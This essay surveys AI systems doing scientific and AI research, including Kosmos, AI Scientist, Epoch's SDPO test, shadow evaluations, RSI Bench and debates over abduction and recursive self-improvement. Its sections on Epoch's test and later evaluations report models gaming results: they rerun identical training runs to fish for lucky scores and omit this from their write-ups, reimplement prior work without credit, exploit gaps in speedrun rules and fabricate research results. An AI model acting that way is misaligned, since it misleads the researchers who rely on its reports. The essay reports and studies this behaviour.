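Kosmos, from FutureHouse's offshoot Edison Scientific, does no laboratory work. People give it a dataset and a broad objective, and it runs for up to 12 hours without further guidance. Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) report in *Kosmos* that the system reads 1,500 papers and executes 42,000 lines of code in an average run. Many agents work in parallel, some on literature and others on data, and keep a shared record of their findings. Kosmos uses this record to choose up to ten tasks for the next round. Every statement in its final reports cites a paper or a piece of code.

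Its most original finding concerns the entorhinal cortex, a brain region that Alzheimer's disease affects early. Researchers gave Kosmos measurements of gene activity in mice of different ages and asked why neurons there are so vulnerable. Kosmos found that the gene for one flippase, a protein that keeps certain fats on the inner side of the cell membrane, became less active with age. It checked whether other flippases made up for the loss and found that nine of them had also declined. It proposed that one of these fats ends up on the outside of the neuron, where it prompts the brain's immune cells to eat the neuron. Genes that help immune cells detect the fat and eat neurons had become more active, which is consistent with this explanation.

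Biologists already knew that this fat acts as an "eat-me" signal, but the researchers who had collected and analysed the data had not connected it with these neurons. The pattern also appeared in data from people with Alzheimer's and, more weakly, in a second set of mouse data. All this evidence is about gene activity. Nobody had yet shown that the fat reaches the neurons' surface or that the immune cells eat the neurons because of it.

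To measure accuracy more generally, Mitchener and colleagues took 102 statements from three Kosmos reports. Scientists checked them without seeing the code or papers that Kosmos had cited.

| Type of statement | Accurate |
|---|---|
| Data analysis | 85.5% |
| Literature review | 82.1% |
| Interpretation, combining the two | 57.9% |
| All | 79.4% |

By these percentages, only 19 of the statements were interpretations, and 11 of those were accurate. With so few, the true accuracy rate could be anywhere from about 36% to 77%. The gap is probably real, but its size is uncertain, and models have improved since.

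The weakness in interpretation matters for conceptual work because new concepts often begin with a disagreement about what a result means. Lavoisier and his rivals agreed that heated lead got heavier, and his achievement was to explain why. A system that usually gets the measurements right but often misinterprets them would struggle to find such an explanation.

Mitchener and colleagues suspect that Kosmos confuses statistically significant results with scientifically valuable ones. *A Second Industrial Enlightenment*, by cpwalker, attributes this kind of problem to training, where developers can easily check a calculation but not a judgement about what a surprising result means. This explanation is plausible, but the Kosmos figures don't test it. The figures may also understate how hard interpretation is, since scientists could mark these interpretations right or wrong using concepts they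 already had.

Outside scientists have found similar unevenness. In *When AI Does Science*, Nusrat and Nusrat (2025) compared three Kosmos hypotheses about radiation with predictions from randomly chosen genes. One held up well. The activity of the gene CDO1 predicted how strongly breast cancer cells switched on a group of genes after radiation, and only 0.39% of random genes predicted this as well. The second, that a set of 12 genes could predict the return of prostate cancer, gave mixed results. The third, which Kosmos had presented as an interesting discovery, was that cells with more active DNA-repair genes would respond more strongly to radiation. Data from four cell lines showed a weak correlation in the opposite direction, and about three-quarters of random gene sets showed a correlation at least as strong.

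### Fast designs, slow experiments

These systems produce hypotheses faster than laboratories can test them. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, warn that making ideas easier to produce may just move the backlog to the laboratory. Existing data can help eliminate bad ideas, but data like those Kosmos uses mostly show correlations, and scientists usually have to intervene to find causes.

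Rentosertib, a drug for a disease that scars the lungs, shows how long confirmation can take. Insilico Medicine used AI to find both the drug's target and the molecule. In February 2021, about 18 months after starting on the target, it announced a candidate ready for preclinical testing. The first patient in the phase III trial received the drug on 9 September 2026, according to the company's announcement, *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3...*. The lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if all goes well. On that schedule, testing would take about nine years, after a year and a half of design. Designing the drug instantly would have shortened the whole process by only about a seventh.

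Clinical trials are an extreme case, and robots can greatly speed up some laboratory work. *The convergent laboratory* (2026) describes a system that makes metal alloys and tests them as catalysts for turning carbon dioxide into useful chemicals. It tests 30 alloys in two hours. Even with this system, chemists edited the machine-learning model by hand to add what they knew about how the reactions work.

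Noise in both the experiment and the analysis is another obstacle. In Robin's phagocytosis test, someone has to decide which signals come from single living cells and which come from clumps, debris or dead cells. Experts make this decision differently, and so does Robin from one run to the next. Robin can analyse the same data ten times and look for agreement, but agreement doesn't help if every run makes the same mistake. Robin's figure for ripasudil was 7.5-fold and the human figure was 1.75-fold, which shows how much can depend on the analysis.

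Much of what an experimenter knows is not in any paper. King lists tacit understanding of experiments among the areas where people are still better than machines. Robin's experimental outlines were not precise enough to follow as instructions, and it needed experts to write good prompts for its data analysis. It also suggested feeding labelled fragments of light-sensing cells to the retinal cells, but the researchers used fluorescent beads because those were available. Co-Scientist cannot learn from most failed experiments because they go unpublished.

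Google has begun connecting Co-Scientist to laboratory equipment. In *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini in the Real-World*, Schmidgall and colleagues (2026) linked it to a partly automated reactor and had it design a safe way to make MXenes, a family of very thin layered materials. The reactor produced a layered material with key structural similarities to MXenes. This first result is promising, but chemists still have to establish exactly what the material is.

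### How much breadth did they use?

A much narrower program has also designed experiments that people had failed to find. In 2014 the physicist Mario Krenn and his fellow students in Vienna spent months trying to find a way to observe a particular quantum state. Krenn then wrote a program called Melvin to search for arrangements of ordinary laboratory components, such as lasers, crystals and mirrors. He left it running overnight, and by morning it had found a design.

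Melvin supplied an arrangement without an explanation. Krenn's adviser, Anton Zeilinger, noticed that the design was asymmetric although the desired state was symmetric, and concluded that a bias towards symmetry had kept the physicists from finding the design. The experiment did not work until four years later. Quanta Magazine quotes Robert Fickler, one of Krenn's colleagues, who thought the advance was more about speed than creative insight: "we could have come up with it as well". Melvin needed no knowledge outside optics because Krenn had already supplied the parts and the goal.

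King's own robot scientist, Adam, is an even stronger case for narrow systems. In the 2000s Adam studied the functions of genes in yeast. It chose experiments that would distinguish between competing hypotheses, ran them with laboratory robots and updated its confidence in each hypothesis. King credits it with the first scientific discoveries made by a machine in this way. Adam had no language model, and people had written its background knowledge of yeast in formal logic. A very narrow system can therefore propose and test new hypotheses if people first describe the possibilities in a form it can search.

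Co-Scientist, Robin and Kosmos do not need that preparation for each subject. Their general-purpose models can read papers on cancer, phages or solar cells and turn an ordinary sentence into a list of hypotheses. This breadth is useful when the relevant facts are scattered across fields, as with the cancer drug for liver scarring, but it also produces many weak ideas. Krenn later trained a system on millions of papers and asked more than 100 researchers to rate the personalised research ideas it generated. About a quarter scored 4 or 5 out of 5, but most scored 1.

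As with AlphaEvolve, the experiments do not show how much of the breadth was necessary. Gottweis and colleagues tried Co-Scientist without some of its agents and search tools, but not with an equally capable model trained only on biology. Such a model might have found KIRA6, since all the relevant research was biomedical, but it would probably have been less useful for the MXene reactor. In every case, though, people set the goal, and the successful hypotheses used existing concepts.

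## Automated machine-learning research

In machine learning, an experiment usually means training a neural network and measuring how well it performs. A research agent can therefore write the code, run it and read the result without waiting for lab work such as growing cells. But a training run can take from seconds to weeks, and its score varies a little each time, so an agent can rarely make a million attempts, as FunSearch could. The subject is also narrow, since a system that only has to improve language-model training doesn't need to know chemistry or cell biology.

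Success in this field can also improve the AI doing the research. If a model finds a better training method, developers can use it on the next model, which may then find further improvements. AlphaEvolve's 1% cut in Gemini's training time was a small example. The full loop, in which AI systems design their own successors without human help, is called recursive self-improvement. It could make the window very short.

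### The AI Scientist and its reviewers

The Japanese company Sakana AI and its academic partners introduced The AI Scientist in 2024. People gave the first version a template, a small working program that trained a network. A language model proposed ideas for changing the template and searched the literature to see whether anyone had already tried them. It then edited the code, ran experiments, used the results to plan the next ones, drew graphs and wrote a paper in the style of a conference submission. A language model then scored the paper using a conference's guidelines for referees.

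The template confined the system to small variations on a program that already worked. The 2025 version, AI Scientist-v2, used no templates. It ran a tree search, branching experiments into several variants and continuing from the promising ones. Sakana submitted three of the system's papers to a workshop at ICLR, a major machine-learning conference, where the referees did not know who had written each paper. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that one paper scored above the acceptance threshold and that Sakana withdrew it, as agreed beforehand. Another company, Intology, reported that its system Zochi had a paper accepted to the main proceedings of ACL, a leading conference on language technology, though people helped prepare the manuscript and answer the referees.

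These acceptances are weaker evidence than they seem. In 2014 and 2021 NeurIPS, another major conference, had two committees judge the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Generating a paper is also cheap, so a developer can submit many and announce only the successes. If each paper had a 10% chance of acceptance, a developer who submitted 20 would have an 88% chance of at least one acceptance. Sakana disclosed that two of its three workshop submissions failed, but three submissions are too few to show how reliable the system is.

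### Inventing a training method

Epoch AI set a numerical target instead of using referees. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test based on Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human invention in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. SDPO is a method for post-training, the stage after a model has learned to predict text, when developers train it to do tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, neither of which had seen the SDPO paper, had to invent a post-training method of their own that beat a strong existing one.

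The two models each had 3,000 GPU-hours, worth thousands of dollars and equivalent to running one specialised processor for four months. Neither had internet access. They had to come up with ideas, implement them, analyse the results and decide when to stop. Owen and Bye expressed each model's improvement over the existing method as a percentage of SDPO's improvement. For example, if the existing method scored 50 and SDPO scored 60, a new method that scored 51.5 would get 15%.

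GPT-5.6 Sol's method reached 35% on a generous reading, but it slowed training considerably. At similar training times, it reached 15%, and even that seems to have come from copying earlier methods that Sol had access to. Claude Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both models exaggerated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs and benefiting from lucky scores. If the scores of identical runs have a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten will be about 1.5 points above the average, even if the new method does nothing. The models' transcripts show that both recognised the problem. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of the network). Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's omitted its own. Both write-ups also barely acknowledged the earlier work their methods were based on.

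By the time Owen and Bye finished, newer models had come out whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly reimplementing SDPO, without mentioning it. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several negative experiments. Owen and Bye also gave Fable 5 the text of the paper. Even with the right idea, none of these attempts matched the original.

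One objection to the test is that it used a single, successful invention. Most people who tried to improve post-training and failed are missing from the published record, so achieving 15% of SDPO's gain does not mean having 15% of an ordinary researcher's ability. Another objection is that Anthropic deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research, as Kirgis and colleagues mention. If those limits applied in Epoch's test, the result may understate what the underlying model could do. Neither objection explains why both models presented lucky runs as improvements.

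### Two unpublished questions

Kirgis and colleagues tested an agent on research that has no numerical target. In what they call a shadow evaluation, they gave the agent the central question of an unpublished paper and had the paper's authors review its answer as they would a conference submission. The agent could not look up the findings, and the reviewers had spent months on the same question.

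They ran it on two NeurIPS submissions. One, Personas, was about how the characters that a language model can adopt are structured and how developers can control them. The other, TabPFN, was about finding a way to detect shifts in the data given to a model that makes predictions from tables. The authors wrote the questions for the agents without hinting at promising approaches.

The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on using the model, and separate credit for GPUs. They could search the web, create subagents and get reviews from several AI tools. The authors gave their finished papers these scores:

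| | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (out of 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (out of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (out of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (out of 6) | 2, reject | 1, strong reject |

Both authors found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas. The Personas agent also made a potentially interesting finding about emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of harmful answers begins to misbehave more widely. It found that training on only the style of such answers did not have this effect.

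The agents went wrong in deciding what to pursue. The Personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration covering three methods. It tested one, saw some basic positive results and stopped exploring after five hours. The TabPFN agent tried six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours based on small experiments. With more than 100 hours left, it began a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called the reasoning a "proof by example" fallacy.

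The agents' AI reviewers noticed many of the same faults as the human experts, including the hand-picked data. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of starting again. They also gave too much weight to the most lenient reviewing tool. Each agent left more than half of its model budget unspent. Both papers ran onto a tenth page, one over the limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without a review.

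Unlike the models in Epoch's test, these agents did not significantly cheat. They began with attractive claims and dropped them when the evidence contradicted them. This may be partly because they had no score to inflate, though the models and instructions also differed.

Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge several objections. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approaches. The original authors had spent far more time and GPU hours on the questions. The agents had to submit something, which may have pushed them towards negative results. Some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. To check whether their software had held the agents back, the team repeated the TabPFN test with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own coding program. This agent found a better, real-world dataset but still ran experiments that were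 too small and made no new contribution.

My main reservation is that the sample was only two papers. Before the test, 12 collaborators gave a median estimate of 30% for the chance of a weak acceptance or better. If that had been the true rate, two independent papers would both have been rejected 49% of the time. The detailed records of how the agents went wrong are therefore more informative than the two rejections.

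### Most of the code, some of the progress

The agents debugged rented GPUs, ran hundreds of experiments and needed human help with only one software bug, although most of the collaborators had also expected them to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. This fits what has happened at the leading laboratories, where AI now writes most of the code. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic adds that this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

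Some of this work goes beyond writing code. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol post-trained a smaller model, Luna, from a fairly vague prompt, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*. The article also cites Anthropic as saying that Claude can handle incremental work between major paradigm shifts, and that people make only a single-digit percentage of directional decisions. In Kuhn's terms, Anthropic is describing normal science. The percentage is hard to interpret because a project can involve hundreds of small choices of direction and only one decision to start it.

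Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that its AI progress was not speeding up significantly, even though AI wrote most of its production code. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) describes an internal index of the company's AI capabilities that had risen at a steady rate. A person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, but the company attributed this to more computing power and organisational investment. According to the model's documentation, cited by FutureSearch, it had not reached DeepMind's warning levels for the automation and acceleration of machine-learning research.

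A few weeks later Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of DeepMind's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, according to The News International (November 2026). He meant AI helping to build its successors, which is a weaker claim than AI designing them alone. His remark is compatible with the October report if improvements are getting harder to find, since AI could then be maintaining a rate of progress that would otherwise have slowed. But I would give the report more weight because it was supported by measurements, while his remark was made in an interview.

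Anthropic appears to have sped up more. METR spent 11 weeks there between August and October 2026, examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice their previous pace (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 times when other laboratories' models are included. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

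Outsiders can't check the whole argument. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the redactions cover the analysis of possible bottlenecks.

A doubling of overall progress would imply a much larger change in the researchers' own work. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, treats progress as the result of both better algorithms and more computing power for training. If each used to contribute one unit of growth a year, and computing power still does, algorithms would have to contribute three units for the total to double from two to four. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times the old rate of algorithmic progress.

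Finding better algorithms in turn takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, a simple economic model gives:

```
rate of algorithmic progress = constant × √(labour × experiment compute)
```

With experiment compute fixed, labour has to increase fourfold to double this rate and ninefold to triple it. Cotra raises the estimate to about tenfold, because faster research also uses up the easy ideas faster. Anthropic staff informally report a gain of about twelvefold. This agreement is encouraging but not a strong check, since staff are estimating their own productivity and the result depends heavily on assuming that labour and compute matter equally.

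METR's estimate is also consistent with the failures in the shadow evaluations. Anthropic's researchers can choose the question, notice a bad experiment and have an agent try again, while Kirgis and colleagues' agents had to do all of that themselves.

### Speed records and newer tests

Most evidence about progress inside companies is secret, but the nanoGPT speedrun is public. Competitors try to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy in the shortest time on fixed hardware. Training time for such a model has fallen about 700-fold since 2019, including gains made before the competition began. Five of the improvements on the public list are attributed to AI, and together account for a fairly small share of the progress.

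People have made the deeper contributions so far. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* gives the example of Muon, a new rule for adjusting a network's weights during training, which cut training time from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes in October 2024. AI has done well at refining known strategies. In a separate task, TTT-Discover wrote a version of a routine used in AlphaFold that ran at least 15% faster than the best human version. The experts who had set the task thought its strategy resembled that of the best humans but was "executed better".

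The speedrun is an imperfect measure. Progress became more regular in September 2025, and some people who set records then may have used AI without saying so. Companies keep their best training methods secret, and some limit what their public models will do in this area. The small share is still informative because the competition has the kind of clear, automatic score that helped AlphaEvolve.

In a related competition, entrants try to train an image classifier as fast as possible on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures. An AI system from the company Hiverge cut the 2.59-second record by about 23%. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* reports that Claude Fable 5 went further, but also exploited gaps in the rules.

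Later models have done better, though not consistently. RSI Bench, released on 2 December, contains 45 research tasks, each with up to 12 hours on one Nvidia H100 processor. Agents are scored on how much of the gap they close between a starting method's result and a theoretically perfect one. In one task the starting method solves 11% of problems, so an agent that solves 74% closes 63 of the remaining 89 percentage points and scores 71%. Yi and Gosai (2026) report in *Introducing RSI Bench* that GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest average score, 29.7%, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 27.4%. GPT-6 Astra, released about a month before GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 24.9%.

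The scale compares models with a perfect result that may be impossible, not with human scores, so the best model's 30% does not mean that it does 30% as well as a person. The differences between tasks are more informative. Agents made real progress on post-training and on the infrastructure for running models, but no model averaged more than 6.2% on pre-training, the first and largest stage of training. Yi and Gosai describe agents that stopped early, tested the wrong ideas and took shortcuts, much as the older models had in the tests by Epoch and by Kirgis and colleagues.

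Another benchmark from November gives agents 12 hours and leaves them to develop their own experiments and measures of success. All five models tested fell below the target on its 25 challenges, according to Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026).

### Compute, judgement or taste?

Three things could explain why the agents are worse at research than at engineering. They may lack computing power for experiments, judge their own results badly, or have weak research taste, which is the ability to tell which ideas are worth pursuing before seeing the results.

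Lack of compute does not explain the rejected papers. The Opus 4.8 agents had money left, and the reviewers mainly complained that the experiments were badly chosen, not that there were too few. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), which tested agents on the whole process from idea to paper, likewise concludes that compute is not the bottleneck. The evidence from the GPT-5.6 Sol rerun is less clear. That agent used up its $3,000 in just over two days and had little left when it began testing a solution on a larger scale. But it had spent most of the money moving from one hypothesis to another, so it might have spent a bigger budget the same way.

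Limited compute better explains what happens inside companies. Engineers can produce eight times as much code without getting eight times as many processors to test it on, and in Cotra's model an eightfold increase in labour alone multiplies the rate of algorithmic progress by only about 2.8. Limited compute may also explain some of the poor pre-training scores on RSI Bench, since 12 hours on one processor is very little for pre-training. However, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop Anthropic from accelerating further over the next year.

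Fable 5.1's attempt at SDPO is good evidence of poor judgement about results. It already had an idea that worked but abandoned it when its own experiments went badly. It may have made a coding mistake, but a good researcher who knew the method had worked elsewhere would have suspected the code first. The TabPFN agent made a similar error when it treated six quick failures as evidence that no solution existed.

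The AI reviews suggest that AI systems already have part of this ability. The reviewers found serious faults in the agents' papers but listed them among minor ones, and mostly recommended a weak rejection where the human experts saw no case for acceptance. Kirgis and colleagues note that a reliable AI reviewer could provide a score for reinforcement learning, which might improve the agents quickly. This test cannot show whether the reviewers were reliable, because both papers were bad and a program that rejected everything would also have been right.

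Better judgement would not prevent misleading reports, since the models in Epoch's test knew that their reruns would inflate the scores. R&D World reports that METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had evaluated before, and that OpenAI acknowledged cases of the model fabricating research results. If people have to check every result, they lose much of the time that the agent saves.

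The evidence for weak taste is strongest where the agent has to decide what would be useful to other researchers. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated METR's measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). In one task, models had to design new tests of AI for METR's staff, who found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models could presumably write the code for such a test, so they probably struggled to work out which tests would give the staff information they wanted.

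The agents' taste varied in the shadow evaluations. They began with ideas much like the experts' own, but did worse when those ideas failed and they needed a new approach. David Africa, who reviewed the Personas paper, observed that the hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting" as the agent discarded each one. Kirgis and his co-authors could not agree on whether this was a lack of creativity, bad reasoning or a tendency to stick to an early view.

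Agents that choose their own questions have similar trouble. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), a coding agent repeatedly picked a question and carried it through to a finished paper with no research advice from people. AI reviewers rated five of these papers borderline or better for a workshop but below main-conference standard, and gave them low marks for novelty and generality. People still had some influence over the questions, because changing the one or two sentences that set the research area during development changed the kind of research the agent did.

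## Forming new concepts and choosing the question

Research agents have struggled most when they had to replace a failed idea or choose the question themselves. No automatic checker covers this part of research. Lean can check that a proof follows from its definitions, but not whether those definitions are worth making. A laboratory can measure a drug's effect only after someone has decided which effect to look for. The evidence is also thinner here than for proteins or proofs. Much of it is argument about what language models could ever do, and the few direct experiments used small models.

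### Three kinds of inference

The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce distinguished deduction, induction and abduction, and the study of Mercury's orbit provides an example of each. The orbit is an ellipse that slowly turns around the Sun. Nineteenth-century astronomers could explain most of this turning by the pull of the other planets, but not the last one degree or so every 8,400 years.

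Deduction applies a rule to a case to get a result. Suppose planets disturb one another's orbits (the rule) and an unseen planet circles close to the Sun (the case). An astronomer can then calculate how much Mercury's orbit should turn (the result). If the premises are true, the result must be true. Induction infers a rule from cases and results. After watching many planets disturb their neighbours' orbits, the astronomer concludes that planets generally do this.

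Abduction starts from a surprising result and proposes something that would explain it. Mercury's orbit turns more than Newton's theory of gravity predicted, so astronomers proposed that an unseen planet might be the cause and named it Vulcan. Similar reasoning had already led them to Neptune, but Vulcan does not exist. In 1915 Einstein explained the extra turning with general relativity, a new theory of gravity. Abduction can therefore supply either a missing fact or a new rule, and the new rule is usually much harder to find.

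### The argument from general relativity

Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can’t jump*, argues that language models cannot do the harder kind. Zahavy works at Google DeepMind and took part in the AlphaProof project, so this is not the complaint of someone who doubts AI in general. According to The Decoder, he accepts that models can pick the most plausible explanation from a set of known candidates, as a doctor matches symptoms to a disease. He denies that they can invent a cause for which no description exists yet. His case study is general relativity, and the argument has four steps:

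1. When Einstein began, observations gave almost no reason to replace Newton's theory of gravity, so he can't have found the new theory by looking for patterns in data.
2. He can't have deduced it either, because general relativity needed new axioms.
3. He got the axioms by abduction, and in particular by imagining physical experiences.
4. Language models have no physical experience to draw on, so they can't do the same.

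The history behind the first step is mostly right. Newton's laws were extremely accurate, and astronomers blamed the anomaly in Mercury's orbit on an unseen planet, Vulcan, rather than on the laws. A program trained to reduce its prediction errors would have had almost no error to reduce. But Mercury's orbit did help Einstein choose between versions of his theory, even if it didn't start him looking for one. By Zahavy's own account, the orbit was one reason Einstein gave up his 1913 version, and he announced the correct prediction a week before he completed the final equations.

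The data contained another clue. In Newton's theory, one number measures how hard an object is to accelerate, and another measures how strongly gravity pulls on it. By Einstein's time, experiments had shown that the two agree to about one part in a billion, which Newton's theory doesn't explain. A theory that needs only one number is simpler, so a search for short descriptions might favor it. Zahavy replies that the simplicity was visible only at the end, after years of complicated and incorrect equations, and that such a search might have just added the hypothetical planet Vulcan. This is a good objection to programs that improve a theory in small steps, but a weaker one to a system that can follow an unpromising idea for a long time before judging it.

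The first step also applies less to language models than it seems. A network trained on planetary positions learns only from its errors about planets, but a language model learns from text. By 1907 the available text included Ernst Mach's attacks on the foundations of mechanics, which were part of Einstein's motivation, so the dissatisfaction that Zahavy says was missing from the data had already been published.

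The second step is true by definition, since deduction starts from axioms. However, Zahavy thinks deduction can do a great deal. A model could detect that the constant speed of light in Maxwell's equations conflicts with Newton's absolute time, he thinks, much as it might detect a bug in code. Given Einstein's assumptions, it could plausibly derive the final equations. It might even have caught the mistake that delayed Einstein by two years, when he and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann came close to the right equations but wrongly concluded that these equations did not reduce to Newton's law for weak gravity.

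He also treats modeling a field theory of gravity on Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism as deduction. But Maxwell's equations don't imply that gravity is a field. That idea is an analogy, and it supplies a new premise. If a language model can take that step, it can do some of what the argument is meant to rule out.

### The man in the falling box

In 1907 Einstein realised that a person falling from a roof would not feel gravity. He also imagined a physicist in a closed box accelerating through empty space. When the physicist lets go of objects, the floor accelerates towards them, so they all seem to fall at the same rate whatever they are made of, as they would on Earth. Einstein concluded that being in the accelerating box is physically the same as being in a box at rest on Earth. This is the equivalence principle, and Zahavy thinks Einstein reached it by comparing an imagined sensation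 with a remembered one.

The evidence for this is largely Einstein's own recollection, including a remark that words did not seem to play any role in his thinking. That shows how one person made a breakthrough, but not that there is no other way to make one. Zahavy also limits his proposal to the physical sciences, and accepts that in mathematics the "experience" may come from abstract structures. If abstract structures can provide that experience in mathematics, it is hard to see why a verbal description of a falling box could never provide it in physics.

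Zahavy moves from Einstein to the limits of machines by comparing language models to the Chinese room, a thought experiment in which someone who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following rules. The philosopher John Searle devised it to argue that the person in the room doesn't understand the conversation. But Searle assumed that the answers are good, so his thought experiment can't show that a language model's answers would be bad.

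Zahavy does name a test of ordinary abduction, the ARC-AGI puzzles. Each puzzle shows two to five pairs of grids, which is too few for statistics, so the solver has to guess a hidden rule that would explain how one grid in each pair turns into the other. In May 2025 Chollet and colleagues reported in *ARC-AGI-2* that OpenAI's o3 scored 3% on the second version of the test. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026), Mowshowitz quotes the organisers' figure of 95.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra. The puzzles' rules combine familiar notions such as symmetry and counting, so they are a long way from the equivalence principle. Still, the rise in scores is a reason to be cautious about calling the next kind of abduction structurally impossible.

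The argument does support the more modest conclusion that nobody trains language models to do this. Next-word prediction rewards a model for continuing text as people wrote it, and reinforcement learning rewards answers that someone can score. Neither directly rewards proposing an axiom whose value physicists would take years to recognise.

Zahavy proposes giving AI systems a world model, a simulated environment such as DeepMind's Genie in which an agent can act and watch what happens, for example by cutting the cable of a simulated lift. This may well help, but it would not have been enough for Einstein, whose achievement was to interpret a familiar result in a new way. Newton's theory also predicts that everything in the accelerating box will seem to fall together, so a simulator built on Newton's laws would have shown him exactly what he imagined.

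### Models that know nothing after 1930

We could learn more from an experiment than from this argument. At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Demis Hassabis suggested training a language model only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it could arrive at general relativity, according to the Chinese newspaper article *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026). This kind of cutoff test avoids the problem that every modern model has already been trained on textbooks that explain the theory.

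The training cutoff affects what success would mean. Einstein published the equivalence principle in 1907, so a model trained on text up to 1911 could have read it. Getting from the principle to the equations would still be formidable, but Zahavy already thinks a model could plausibly do it. To test whether a model could arrive at the principle itself, the training text would have to stop before 1907.

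Two smaller projects have tried earlier and later cutoff dates for the training text. Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained a model on text from before 1900 and tried to get it to produce quantum mechanics and relativity. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a larger model trained on English books, newspapers, journals, patents and court cases from before 1931.

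| | Hla's model | Talkie |
|---|---|---|
| Training text ends | 1899 | 1930 |
| Parameters (adjustable numbers) | 3.29 billion | 13 billion |
| Training text | About 22 billion tokens | 260 billion tokens |
| Best answer | Light breaks up into many separate pulses | A decoder for a simple cipher |
| Known leaks | Some text from after 1900 in the standard version | The Second World War, the United Nations, the division of Germany |

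Hla first trained the model to predict old text. Hugging Face's *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* page describes how one version was then trained on physics texts, followed by reinforcement learning on observations that nineteenth-century physics could not explain. The model had to work out why that physics failed. This makes the project a small test of the idea that language models lack only the right training.

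One of those observations was the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal. Only light of certain colours does this, and making light of other colours brighter does not help. Einstein explained the effect by proposing that light comes in packets whose energy depends on colour. Hla's model once answered that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which 张 considers close to the idea of light quanta. The wording is close, but the pulses don't explain the effect unless their energy depends on colour. Newton had also described light as a stream of particles, so the model could have picked up something similar from old books. Hla also gave the model Einstein's lift thought experiment. Most of its answers failed, and it tended to imitate the language of old physics without connecting the phenomena.

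The prompts gave the model a good deal of help. A physicist in 1899 knew of many unexplained observations but could not tell which would overturn the existing theory, whereas Hla knew which ones would and showed those to the model. Including the lift in the prompts was an even bigger hint, since Zahavy's argument is about how someone comes to imagine the lift.

Levine and colleagues suggest inventions from just after 1930 as targets, including the helicopter, the photocopier and Alan Turing's theoretical computer. Their closest test so far was a programming exercise. Talkie's training data contained no computer programs, so they gave it a few examples in the modern language Python and allowed it 100 attempts at each new problem. It solved some, but every correct answer was either a single simple line or a small change to one of the examples. In the best case, the example encoded a message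 by moving each letter five places forward, and the model wrote the decoder by changing a plus to a minus. Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. With 100 attempts, the model could also have found a one-character change by luck, though larger models of this kind did slowly get better at the exercise.

### Why the failures prove so little

Both models are tiny by current standards. The computing power needed to train a model is roughly proportional to its number of parameters times the number of training tokens. By that measure, talkie took about 47 times as much as the basic version of Hla's model. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens, so it took about 16 times as much as talkie. Nobody expected GPT-3 to discover a law of physics, even though its training text covered modern physics.

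A small model's failure to get from older physics to relativity is only weak evidence that language models can't do so in principle. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that they can. If a small model would have only a 1% chance of succeeding even if it is possible in principle, its failure should lower the estimate from 50% to 49.7%. If a much larger model would have a 50% chance, its failure should lower the estimate from 50% to 33%.

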